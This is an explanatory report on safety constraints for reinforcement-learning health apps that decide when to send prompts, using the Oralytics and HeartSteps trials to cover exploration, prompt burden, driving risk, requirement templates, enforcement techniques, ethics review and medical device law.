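# Safety constraints for reinforcement learning systems that deliver interventions to people

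## How a system learns when to prompt people

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, records the results and increasingly chooses the actions that led to good ones. Some health apps use it to decide when to send a prompt, which is an unrequested message, usually a phone notification, that encourages someone to walk, brush their teeth or take a medicine. The program learns by trying its options on the people it serves, so a bad option reaches someone before the program has the data to drop it. Safety constraints are limits that designers set in advance on what the system may do to people, including while it is still learning.

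Apps like these are one form of the just-in-time adaptive intervention. The scoping review *Ecological momentary interventions for mental health* quotes the definition by Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues, who describe it as a design meant to give "the right type/amount of support, at the right time" as a person's situation changes. Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty (2022) break the design into parts in *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*. At each decision time, when the system may act, a rule uses information about the person to choose from a set of options. The rule aims at a short-term outcome, such as steps in the next half hour, which the designers expect to contribute to a long-term one, such as a healthier heart.

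A psychologist could write a fixed rule for when to prompt people. But *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) points out that behavioural theory is often too immature to specify which message will work at which moment. This is the main reason for letting a program adjust the rule as data come in.

### One decision, taken apart

Take a toothbrushing app that must settle, at four in the afternoon, whether to send a reminder this evening.

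The *state* is what the app has on record about the person when it decides whether to prompt them. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the four facts used by Oralytics, a dental app that serves as an example throughout this report: whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that week (the dose), and whether they had opened the app the day before. The state leaves out nearly everything else in the person's life, so a sick child or a night shift shows up only as unexplained variation in brushing.

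The *action* is what the app does, in this case sending a prompt or not sending one. Designers rule out sending at some moments, such as when phone sensors suggest that the person is driving.

The *reward* is the number the program is designed to maximise. For a toothbrushing app, it might be the seconds of good brushing that evening. Irritation affects the program only if it leads to less brushing or the designers score it separately. Deliu and colleagues note that the long-term outcome usually plays no formal part in the optimisation either, and designers rely on existing knowledge that more brushing now means healthier gums later.

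The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a probability for each action. If the policy gives sending a reminder a probability of 0.7 in this evening's state, the app chooses at random, with a 70% chance of sending it. The system learns by changing the policy as it collects more records of state, action and reward.

### Exploration, with numbers

Suppose the app has sent the reminder on 18 occasions and withheld it on 18 others, all in much the same state, and the person brushed 10 seconds longer on average after a reminder. Brushing is erratic, so let its standard deviation from one occasion to the next be 60 seconds. (The noise variance that Trella and colleagues built into their model implies about 62.) The standard error of the 10-second difference is then

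60 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 20 seconds.

The reminder looks better by only half a standard error, which is very weak evidence. An app that always took the better-looking option would still send the reminder every time. If chance had made the reminder look worse, the same app would stop sending it and collect no more data on it, so it could not correct the mistake if reminders do help. Learning systems avoid this by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an action that currently looks worse, partly to learn its effect.

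Thompson sampling controls exploration by choosing each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. If the program starts by treating all effect sizes as equally likely, the probability that the reminder helps is Φ(10/20) = Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the app sends the reminder 69% of the time. As the evidence gets stronger, the app explores less. If the 10-second gap persists until there are 72 occasions of each kind, the standard error halves to 10 seconds and the probability of sending rises to Φ(1), about 0.84.

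Exploration fades slowly, though. If the person had instead brushed 10 seconds less after a reminder over those 144 occasions, Thompson sampling would still send one 16% of the time. Each of those reminders would interrupt someone to gather information, even though the evidence so far favors not sending them.

A *contextual bandit* makes this kind of estimate for each state, or context. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine.) There was too little data to estimate each state entirely separately, so Oralytics and HeartSteps (a physical activity app and the second running example) both relied on the assumption that the benefit of a prompt is a weighted sum of a few features of the state. The program learns the weights and how uncertain they are, then uses both to compute the probability of sending a prompt in any state, including one it has no data on.

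### Why deployed systems mostly use bandits

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a contextual bandit as a decision process with a horizon of one step. It assumes, for example, that tonight's reminder affects only tonight's brushing. Full reinforcement learning drops this assumption and also estimates how an action changes later states.

Prompting a person affects how they respond later, but a standard bandit algorithm assumes that it doesn't. Prompts cause burden (annoyance, interruption and effort), and repeated prompts cause habituation, a weakening response. Liao and colleagues explain that a prompt tends to raise the immediate reward and lower later ones, so a bandit algorithm that considers only the immediate reward may send too many prompts.

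Designers use bandits anyway because they have so little data. Each Oralytics participant had only 140 occasions, fewer than the 144 in the example above. Data from one participant would not be enough to tell, even by the end of the trial, whether a 10-second benefit was real. Estimating effects on later days too makes the estimates noisier and the learning slower. Liao and colleagues reviewed five earlier health apps that learned while in use, and four of them pursued only the immediate reward. For HeartSteps, they compromised by using a bandit with a correction for a prompt's expected negative effects later on, and the Oralytics team did something similar.

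Pooling participants' records is another way to learn from limited data. If 70 people all responded to reminders alike, combining their records would shrink that 10-second standard error to about 1.2 seconds. But people respond differently, so a pooled policy that suits the average participant may suit an easily irritated one badly. Trella and colleagues re-ran their trial in simulation to compare pooling with a separate policy for each participant, and pooling led to slightly more brushing, 69.7 seconds against 69.4. That difference is a weak reason to prefer one policy for everybody, although their simulations before the trial had also favored pooling.

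### Oralytics and HeartSteps

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Participants received an electric toothbrush that reported their brushing and stayed in the trial for 70 days, with two decision times a day. Every Sunday morning the program updated a single shared policy, a variant of Thompson sampling, using data from everyone enrolled so far. Accounts differ slightly on when prompts arrived. Trella and colleagues report that they came in the hour before a person's usual brushing time, while *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they came at the usual time itself, which each person had stated on joining.

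HeartSteps began with a micro-randomised trial, a study that randomises each participant many times. Five times a day for 42 days, or up to 210 times per person, the app chose at random what to send to each of 37 sedentary adults. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. Because the choice was random, the difference in step counts over the next 30 minutes between moments with and without a suggestion measures the suggestion's effect. However, the trial compares moments, not people with and without the app, so it can miss harm that builds up over time. If prompts slowly wear someone down, so that they walk less after prompted and unprompted moments alike, the difference can stay the same.

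Later versions of HeartSteps, for people with stage 1 hypertension, had two components that sent messages.

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how HeartSteps learned when to send activity suggestions to 91 users. Each user chose five decision times a day, and the reward was the logarithm of the step count in the following 30 minutes. The system sent suggestions at fixed probabilities for a week, then switched to Thompson sampling, with a separate learner for each user that updated every night. Unlike Oralytics, which pooled data from all its users, HeartSteps did not pool data across users, though it started each learner from the earlier trial's data.

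The system did not learn from people's responses when deciding whether to send messages to interrupt sitting. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* that it checked every five minutes through a twelve-hour day whether the person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. If so, and if a message was permitted, it randomized whether to send one, with probabilities set to average 1.5 messages a day. Participants could therefore receive prompts from two sources, and a limit on one would not have capped the total. They took part for 90 days in the second version (2019 to early 2020) and 270 days in the third (late 2019 to February 2021).

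### Why safety differs from safety in robotics

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning focuses on machines. When a robot arm hits a table, the harm occurs at a specific time and place, and a sensor can detect it. Engineers can also let the robot fail thousands of times in simulation first. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation, where crashes did no damage, and then raced with a fixed policy. They count robots that work with people among the hard cases, so the difficulty comes from the people a system's actions affect.

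The harm from prompting usually builds up slowly over many reminders, and no sensor measures how fed up a person is. The same ten messages can seem helpful to one person and feel like nagging to another. Often the first clear sign of harm is that someone mutes the notifications or deletes the app, and the system can then no longer put things right.

People also change, partly because of the prompts. Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from the first HeartSteps trial that the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer a person had been in the study. In Oralytics, the prompt times stayed fixed, but some people's routines changed and others had misjudged their routine from the start. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the half-days when a person both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first, so the prompt was only an interruption. Learning also creates a feedback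 loop, which *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes. Past data shape the prompts, the prompts shape behaviour, and the behaviour becomes the next data, so a small fault can grow with each cycle.

Simulation is less useful for prompting people than for racing a car. Trella and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 72 Oralytics participants with usable data. Overall, the simulated trial closely matches the real one, with no brushing at 47.3% of decision times against 47.7%. Predictions for single occasions are off by 48 seconds on average, though much of that error is random variation that no model could remove. The model's assumptions are a more serious problem for safety. The team did not allow a prompt to reduce the brushing that directly followed it, because they thought such an effect made no sense. They also gave each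 simulated person a fixed daily chance of opening the app, regardless of how many prompts that person received, so a designer can't use such a model to find out how many prompts drive people away.

### Limits on the finished policy and limits on the learning

A designer might require that the system, once it has learned, send no more than one prompt a day on average. An engineer can check this before release by working out how often the finished policy would send prompts, but the limit doesn't apply during the weeks of learning. Suppose that reminders do a particular person no good, but early luck makes them look useful, as in the example above. With two decision times a day and a 0.69 probability of sending a prompt at each, the person gets about 1.4 prompts a day. By the end, the probability has fallen to 0.16, or about one prompt every three days. The finished policy therefore meets the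 limit, even though the person was prompted more often than that for weeks while the system learned.

Unlike in a racing simulator, a policy's behavior while it is learning matters in a health app, because the learning period can be someone's whole experience of the app. The Oralytics policy changed every week, and because people joined gradually, the earliest participants had the policy based on the least data. A limit on only the finished policy would have covered, at most, the last days of the last people to join.

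A limit on the learning has to hold from the first day, when the system's estimates are at their worst, so it cannot depend on those estimates being right. The follow-on Oralytics trial, still running when Gullapalli and colleagues reported on it in July 2026, largely meets this requirement. Its system learns only what time to send a prompt. Twice a day, it decides at random whether to send one, with probability 0.5. This fixes the average at one prompt a day from the outset, although if the two decisions are independent, one day in four still brings two prompts. The drawback is that a person who responds badly to prompts keeps getting as many as everyone else.

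## Turning possible harms into written requirements

The follow-on Oralytics trial fixes the average at one prompt a day, which anyone with the delivery log can check. Most concerns about a prompting system start out much vaguer. A clinician might say that people mustn't feel nagged, or that a reminder could come at a bad moment, but an engineer can't test software against either statement. The team first has to list the possible harms and any evidence for each, then turn each harm into a requirement precise enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the system breached it.

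### A prompt at a dangerous moment

Driving is the clearest case. Reagan reports in *Distracted driving* that, in studies that recorded more than 3,000 drivers, crash risk was two to six times higher when drivers were handling a phone than when nothing distracted them. US police reports for 2024 link 437 deaths to cellphone use, about 1% of road deaths. Reagan thinks such figures are almost certainly too low, because drivers often don't volunteer that they were on the phone.

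A prompt may distract a driver who never touches the phone. *Fear of Missing Out Predicts Distraction by Social Reward Signals* cites laboratory evidence that just receiving a notification makes people worse at tasks that demand attention. In *The hidden cost of a smartphone*, Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues (2022) paired a letter-recognition task with sounds, and people responded more slowly when the sound was a phone notification. This risk applies to apps like BariFit, which supported people after weight-loss surgery and could not detect driving. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* notes that BariFit sent its suggestions as text messages, which people could read at their convenience, but a driver would still hear the message arrive.

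None of these studies measured crashes caused by health prompts, and doing a letter task is very different from driving on a motorway. The case for a strict rule is that missing one walking suggestion does a person very little harm, so even a small added crash risk outweighs it.

An app can't rely on the phone's own driving mode. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Use of Smartphone-Limiting Technology to Combat Distracted Driving*, explain that phones detect driving from a Bluetooth link to the car or from motion typical of a vehicle. Blocking seems to help, as the odds of a driver doing something on the phone were 41% lower with the feature on in their on-road study. But they cite an earlier finding that only 20.5% of iPhone users used it, and on only a quarter of their trips.

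### Too many prompts

Much of the evidence on burden comes from interviews. One participant in *Health Care Workers' Experience With a Psychological Self-Monitoring App* switched off the app's notifications because it rang at midnight, or at five in the morning on days off. *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study* lists why 17 psychiatric outpatients stopped using a support app. Three found the push messages annoying, four hadn't noticed them, and six said their health complaints were too severe.

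*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger trial, which followed 1,565 newly qualified doctors for six months. Each week, the app randomly assigned each intern to prompts about mood, activity or sleep, or to no prompts. Interns got an average of 3.5 prompts in a prompted week. Activity prompts slightly increased steps and sleep prompts slightly increased sleep, but there was also evidence that prompts in general slightly lowered mood, which an app that measured only steps would not have detected.

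The evidence on habituation is mixed. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a six-week trial with 93 participants, sending a text message initially added 729 steps a day, but the effect then shrank, as it had in HeartSteps. However, NeCamp and colleagues found no strong evidence that effects changed over six months. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, a trial of the alcohol-reduction app Drink Less, didn't detect a shrinking effect either, although it measured whether people used the app, which takes less effort than walking.

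It is also unclear whether frequent prompts drive people away. The Drink Less trial compared no notifications, a fixed daily one and a random mix, and found no significant difference over 30 days in how soon people stopped using the app. In *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, a small trial of a stress-management app, people in the daily group received an average of 10 notifications and used the app on 3.6 days, while those in the occasional group received 4.5 and used it on 2.5 days. Use varied so much within each group that this difference is weak evidence of an effect, and just over half of all participants had stopped using the app within two weeks.

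Users often blame the prompts. In *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25. The young people they consulted said that frequent, intrusive notifications contributed to disengagement, but the studies rarely measured fatigue. The trials of Drink Less and the stress app tested roughly one notification a day at most, so they neither refute the complaint nor give a designer reason to think that five a day is safe.

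### The wrong message for a vulnerable person

One of the messages in the intern trial read: "Treat yourself to your favorite meal. You've earned it!" This wouldn't bother most people, but it could harm someone with an eating disorder who already believes that food has to be earned. The trial also sent interns a message stating that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5% after the internship begins, although nearly half of the participants had experienced an episode of depression.

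Trial averages are a poor way to detect harm from messages like these. If 2% of people have a history of an eating disorder, a trial the size of Oralytics, with 79 participants, would include one or two of them. Even severe harm to both would be hard to detect in the average. Clinicians consider this harm plausible and serious, which is enough to put it on the list without waiting for trial data.

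Learning can make the problem worse. Someone who sprains an ankle walks less, and the app records the low step count but not the cause. NeCamp and colleagues estimated that activity prompts increased daily steps by 165 after a week averaging 5,625 a day, and reduced them by 60 after a week averaging 12,100. A system that learned this pattern would send more walking suggestions to the person with the sprain.

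Worsening mental health raises a similar difficulty. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a trial protocol for a chronic pain app, describes a plan to send more frequent notifications to people whose mental health symptoms have recently worsened. Support could do the most good then, but if the symptoms include suicidal thoughts, the person needs a clinician, and a rule that only sends more automated messages doesn't provide one.

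Advice can also be wrong without being dangerous. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that a fixed step goal can discourage people and even reduce their activity. *Research Opportunities and Visions for Smart and Pervasive Health* (Mynatt, Hager and colleagues, 2017) calls for software that filters health messages to avoid harmful or conflicting advice, but it is a research agenda and does not test such a filter.

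### Too few prompts

An app can stay within every limit on prompting by sending no prompts, but then it doesn't help anyone. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) counts too few prompts as a harm, as well as too many, because people lose the benefit they joined for. This happened in Oralytics when one part of the software didn't wait long enough for another to reply and gave some participants a blank schedule. Staff noticed the problem, and engineers fixed it the next business day.

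In the health care workers' study, people who got no notifications reported forgetting the app or losing interest. The messaging platform's rules prevented the chatbot in *Engagement with mHealth Alcohol Interventions* from sending notifications on later days once a user had failed to answer one, and some users who had only been busy gradually stopped using it.

Other designers have chosen a similar rule on purpose. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* mentions a commercial wellness app that, to spare its users, stopped sending prompts to anyone who had ignored a certain number of recent ones. The rule protects people who are fed up, but it also cuts off people who had a hectic week, because the phone's records look the same for both.

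### Bystanders and batteries

NeCamp and colleagues showed their messages on the phone's lock screen, and one message gave the range of the person's mood scores over the past two weeks. A coworker could read that from across a desk. SARA, an app for young people who reported binge drinking or marijuana use, sent song lyrics and celebrity quotes before its daily survey. Its designers chose these to encourage people to fill in the survey, but they also revealed nothing private. Any app can get the same protection by showing neutral text until the person unlocks the phone. This takes so little work that a designer can require it without knowing how often bystanders read prompts.

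Trella and colleagues also list harm to the phone, such as a drained battery or full storage. The HeartSteps check for long periods of sitting, for example, ran 144 times a day. Someone with a flat battery can't call for help, and this harm is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve a prompt.

### Harm confined to a subgroup

The intern trial shows that an average effect can hide both a benefit and a harm. A week of prompts raised an intern's mood by an estimated 0.19 points if it had averaged 3 the week before, but lowered it by an estimated 0.12 points if it had averaged 9. NeCamp and colleagues suggest that an improved app would send prompts only when the previous week's mood was below 7. Since the median weekly mood was 7.33, that rule would have meant no prompts in more than half of all weeks.

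The previous week's mood was a better predictor of who benefited than gender or history of depression, which predicted little. The same intern could therefore be harmed in July and helped in October. A requirement that protects subgroups defined only by age, sex or diagnosis would miss this change in risk.

These effects are small, and mood was self-reported. For steps and sleep, the simpler model estimated that prompts after good weeks did harm, but a more flexible analysis suggested they had roughly no effect. The step result also depended on how the team filled in missing data. NeCamp and colleagues want further trials before their cut-offs are widely used.

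### A template with six fields

Each harm on the list can become a requirement once the team has specified the event to avoid, how and over what period to measure it, whether the limit applies to each person or on average, the threshold, and what happens if the limit is breached. The table gives these details for three cases. The daily maximum of three is only an example.

| Field | No prompt while driving | Daily maximum | Weight message to someone with an eating disorder |
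|---|---|---|---|
| Event to avoid | The phone shows or sounds a prompt while the person is driving | A person receives more than the maximum number of prompts, counting every part of the app that sends them | A person with a current or past eating disorder receives a message about weight, calories or earning food |
| How to measure it | Motion sensors or a Bluetooth link to a car, checked at the moment of delivery | The phone's delivery log | Clinicians label every message before launch; people answer a screening question on joining and can change their answer at any time |
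| Period | Every delivery | Any 24 hours in a row | From the first message until the person leaves |
| Each person or average | Each person | Each person | Each person |
| Threshold | Zero; missing sensor data counts as driving | Three | Zero; an unanswered question counts as a yes |
| On breach | The app drops the prompt; if one gets through, engineers review the detector | The app withholds the extra prompt; if one gets through, prompts stop for that person until engineers find the cause | The app blocks the message; if one gets through, a clinician contacts the person and the team rechecks its labels |

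The event and its measurement need separate fields because they are never quite the same. A motion sensor detects a moving vehicle, but the person may be a passenger. It can also miss a drive. Suppose that an app sends three prompts a day for 90 days, that one in 20 would arrive during a drive, and that the detector misses one drive in 20. Then 13.5 of the 270 prompts would coincide with driving, and the app would still send about 0.7 of them to each person on average. Across 100 users, about 70 prompts would arrive during a drive even though the software followed its rule. A requirement of zero prompts during drives therefore needs a second requirement that limits how often the detector may fail.

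The timing of the measurement also matters. Oralytics scheduled prompts in advance so that people would still get some if a connection failed. An app that does this has to check again for driving when it delivers each prompt, because it can't predict days ahead who will be in a car.

A limit of three prompts per calendar day lets an app send three before midnight and three more at breakfast. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this.

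Whether a limit applies to each person or on average can change its meaning entirely. In the first HeartSteps trial, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 at each of five daily decision times, for an average of three a day. If a person was available every time, the chance of getting four or five in a day was

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34.

The trial could meet an average limit of three prompts a day and still exceed three on about 14 of its 42 days. Averages across people hide even more. If nine people get no prompts and the tenth gets ten a day, the average is one.

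The last field makes a requirement enforceable. In the table, each case has two responses, one for a proposed action that would break the rule and one for a breach that has already reached someone. Blocking a prompt needs no human attention, but a prompt that gets past the block means something has failed and may keep failing until someone investigates.

The eating disorder column may miss people who don't disclose the illness or don't recognise it, and careful wording can't fix that. A team could instead leave messages about weight out of the app unless a person asks for them. That works for a toothbrushing app, but an app like BariFit centres on weight, so the team would need clinicians to assess people before they join.

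### Where the numbers come from

A threshold of zero is easy to justify, but it is harder to explain why a threshold should be three prompts a day rather than two or six. Designers have drawn such numbers from pilots, interviews, clinicians and users' own settings, none of which gives a firm answer.

The HeartSteps team judged that two activity suggestions a day would limit burden and habituation. During the pilot, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average number sent to three a day, hoping that people would see two. This was sensible on average, but someone who always had the phone in hand would see all three, one more than the team had thought right. For BariFit, which used similar suggestions, the team expected people to tolerate about 1.5 a day.

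In interviews, people differed in how many notifications a day they found acceptable. In *Preferences for an Experience Sampling Method–Based Tool*, employed patients with problem substance use found 8 to 10 a day too many and suggested 3 to 5. Patients who were unemployed or in hospital considered 8 to 10 feasible, and some thought the notifications might help structure the day. *Acceptability and experience of a smartphone symptom monitoring app* reports that people with psychosis mostly found two prompts a day tolerable, though a few wanted only one, or wanted to know when it would come. All of these prompts asked people to answer questions, which takes more effort than reading a reminder, so the numbers don't apply directly to an app like Oralytics.

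Clinicians are the best source for limits on content, such as which messages could harm someone with an eating disorder. They have less evidence for setting limits on frequency. Users' settings show what they want only if they have changed them, because someone who keeps the default may be happy with it or may never have found the settings menu.

A direct test would randomise people to different daily maximums and count how many drop out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dropout from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all, more than seven times as many as Oralytics enrolled. Until someone runs such trials, a team should record where each number came from and treat it as provisional. Research ethics and law can also impose limits that don't depend on this evidence.

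### Two tensions

Limits on over-prompting can cause under-prompting, and vice versa, so a system needs both a maximum and a minimum number of prompts. In the Drink Less trial, a notification made people 3.5 times as likely to use the app in the next hour and 1.3 times as likely over 24 hours, but a policy of regular notifications didn't keep people using the app longer. If that holds elsewhere, skipping an occasional prompt loses little more than a brief increase in use, which favours a low maximum. The case for a low maximum is weaker when a single missed prompt matters, as with a reminder to take medicine.

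The app also shouldn't enforce a minimum number of prompts the way it enforces a maximum. If someone receives too few, it's safer for the app to alert a member of staff, who can find out why. Someone who drives for a living may be unavailable for most of the day, and so may someone whose phone sensors are off, because the app treats missing data as driving. If the app had to reach the minimum anyway, it would send prompts when another requirement forbids it.

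The other tension is between protecting people by rule and letting them choose. Rules protect people who never open the settings. Anderson and colleagues surveyed 300 drivers about their phones' driving mode. Of the drivers who had stopped using it, 60% said they forgot to turn it on, and 32% of those who had never used it didn't know it existed. But a rigid rule can backfire. The health care worker whose phone rang at midnight switched off every notification from the app. A setting for quiet hours might have kept the useful ones.

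One option is to let people tighten any limit but loosen a limit only when they alone bear the risk. A person could lower the daily maximum, pause prompts for an afternoon or ask for more reminders, but couldn't switch off the driving rule, because a crash can kill somebody else. Passengers would miss some prompts as a result, which is a minor loss.

Messages about weight don't fit this division neatly. The risk falls on the person who asks for them, but an eating disorder can make someone want them. Mynatt and colleagues make the related point that patients who are depressed or stressed may be unable to make decisions they could manage at other times, so the split between automation and personal choice should shift with the patient's condition. A clinician could approve the request and review it later, but that takes staff time, and an app with a million users and no clinicians would probably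 have to refuse.

### Matching requirements to techniques

The completed template largely determines how to enforce a requirement. If the threshold is zero and the app can detect the situation before it acts, engineers can forbid the action. If some harm is acceptable for enough benefit, the learning system has to weigh the two. If the harm shows up only in later data, the team can't block it in advance and has to monitor for it.

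| Kind of requirement | Technique | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action: never do this in that situation | Remove the action from the options, or add an action filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule | Prompts while driving; weight messages to someone with an eating disorder; private details on a lock screen | Fails when the app doesn't recognise the situation |
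| Prompt limit: no more than a set number per period | A counter inside the action filter | Too many prompts | One number suits some people badly |
| Penalty: avoid this unless the benefit is large | Subtract an amount from the reward | Habituation | A high enough expected reward outweighs it |
| Cost limit: keep total harm below a level on average | A constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward while holding expected total cost under a limit | Burden over weeks or months | Some people can exceed the average |
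| Exploration limit: don't experiment too far | Clipping, which keeps the probability of a prompt between a minimum and a maximum, or staying close to a baseline policy already accepted as safe enough | Too many or too few prompts while the system is still learning | The minimum also sends prompts to people who respond badly to them |
| Monitoring: notice harm and respond | Alarms, staff checks and a fallback that takes over when the system fails | Dropout, blank schedules, drained batteries, harm to a subgroup | Acts only after the harm has begun |

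Many harms need more than one row. A filter can block messages about weight for people who disclosed an eating disorder, but only monitoring can find someone who didn't disclose one and has started skipping meals, and only if somebody asks. Excessive prompting may need a counter to limit prompts on the worst days and a penalty to reduce their gradual burden on ordinary days. When two techniques cover the same harm, the team should set the stricter one without assuming that the other works. If the team sets a daily maximum of ten prompts because it expects the penalty to keep the number near two, a penalty that is too small could leave people receiving ten a day.

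## What research ethics and law require

A university that tests a prompting app on people needs approval from an ethics board. A company that sells one may be subject to medical device law and, in the European Union, the AI Act. The rules that apply depend mostly on who runs the app and what they claim it does, and much less on how it learns or how many prompts it sends.

### Ethics review of a treatment that keeps changing

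In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers research on people that most federal agencies fund or conduct. An institutional review board, a committee that judges whether a study treats its participants ethically, must approve the study before it starts and any later change before researchers make it. Researchers may make a change without prior approval only when it is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. In the EU, national rules govern most behavioural research.

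A board can review the procedure that updates a learning system, but it could not review each update, because the system may change every night. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a trial that enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and used a bandit algorithm to choose activity prompts for a quarter of them. The team retrained the algorithm every week on pooled data. A board approved the protocol beforehand and had to approve any amendments, with the same exception for immediate hazards. This most naturally means that weekly retraining carries out the protocol, while a new reward or a second daily prompt would amend it.

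The limits on the system are a large part of what an ethics board approves. PEARL sent one prompt a day, at 6 am or 3 pm, from a library of about 155 messages. A board member could read them all in an hour. The team drafted some of the messages with language models, and behavioural experts checked those drafts. If an app wrote a new message for each occasion, the board could review only a description of what people might receive.

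Consent is also difficult because researchers cannot tell participants what the policy will be in week eight. They must tell people what will happen to them, what risks are foreseeable and that they can leave without penalty. For a learning system, that means explaining that each prompt depends partly on chance, that the probabilities will change as data come in and, if the system pools data across participants, that other people's responses will affect what they receive. Hard limits make consent to an unknown policy more meaningful because researchers can state the most prompts a person could get in a day and the kinds of message the app will never send.

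The Common Rule defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to adjust its own prompts usually falls outside that definition, even if it randomises a million users. Those users have no ethics board to protect them and depend on product law instead.

### Changing the algorithm during a trial

Trella and colleagues explain that the US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register their design in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. If engineers doubled the penalty for prompting halfway through a trial, early and late participants would have tested different systems, and other scientists couldn't tell which one produced the result. The Oralytics team therefore designed its algorithm to run without ad hoc changes and chose its fallbacks before the trial.

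A team can change a registered protocol if the board approves and the team updates the public record, but the result is then harder to interpret. To avoid this, a team may leave a known flaw in place until the trial ends, which is a drawback for participants. Lee and colleagues registered PEARL retrospectively, which avoids that pressure, but readers can't check from the registry what the team decided in advance.

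The immediate-hazard exception covers only some of the harms on a designer's list. If a broken detector let prompts reach drivers, the team could switch the prompts off at once and inform the board afterwards. Irritation that builds up over six weeks probably wouldn't qualify. A team can avoid waiting for approval by including its response in the original protocol. If the protocol requires staff to remove any message that five people report as upsetting, staff who do so are following the approved design.

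### Safety boards and adverse events

NIH also requires every clinical trial it funds to have a safety monitoring plan scaled to the trial's risk. Trials that run at several sites and carry potential risk must have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of experts who review results as they accumulate. A trial of prompts at a single clinic may not need a board.

If there is a board, it should see results separately for each version of the policy. Suppose 2% of participants complain in a normal week and a faulty update in week nine doubles that to 4%. The average over all nine weeks rises only to 2.2%, which looks like noise.

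Adverse-event reporting is a poor way to detect the burden an intervention places on participants. An adverse event is an unfavourable medical occurrence, and a serious one involves an outcome such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Muting an app out of exasperation meets neither definition. The Common Rule also requires prompt reporting of unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk, but some annoyance with notifications is usually expected. A team that wants its safety board to hear about muted notifications has to list them in the protocol as reportable.

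### When an app becomes a medical device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. A product can qualify if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages healthy living and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating an illness.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, updated its interpretation on 6 January 2026. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products whose makers make either of two kinds of claim. The first concerns general health, such as fitness or sleep, and doesn't mention disease. The second links a healthy habit to a chronic disease. That link must be generally accepted, and the maker may claim only that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living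 well with" it.

One of the FDA's examples is a product that promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The maker of a commercial version of HeartSteps could make that claim, but the policy would not cover the same code if the maker claimed that it treats high blood pressure. Some products with disease-related claims may still meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against them. The agency also warns that a product covered by the policy is not necessarily safe or effective.

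A product fails the low-risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA accepts software that reminds people to keep out of the sun when ultraviolet levels are high, which is the example closest to a prompting app. The test does not cover how often reminders come, how they make people feel or whether the software learns.

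Apps that use body sensors need more care. The FDA now accepts some products that estimate measures such as blood pressure for wellness purposes, but it excludes those whose label or interface refers to specific diseases or prompts people to take clinical action. That exclusion seems to conflict with the permission to mention high blood pressure. It appears among the paragraphs on sensors, which suggests that it applies only to products that use them, though the wording doesn't make this certain.

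The main law in the EU is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which includes preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Recital 19 excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's approved phrases, so a claim about preventing high blood pressure that is acceptable in the United States could make an app a device in the EU.

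European law also sorts medical device software into risk classes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and an independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess it. Software that fits none of the higher categories is class I, and its manufacturer can usually certify it alone. This difference also matters under the AI Act.

### Approval for an algorithm that will change

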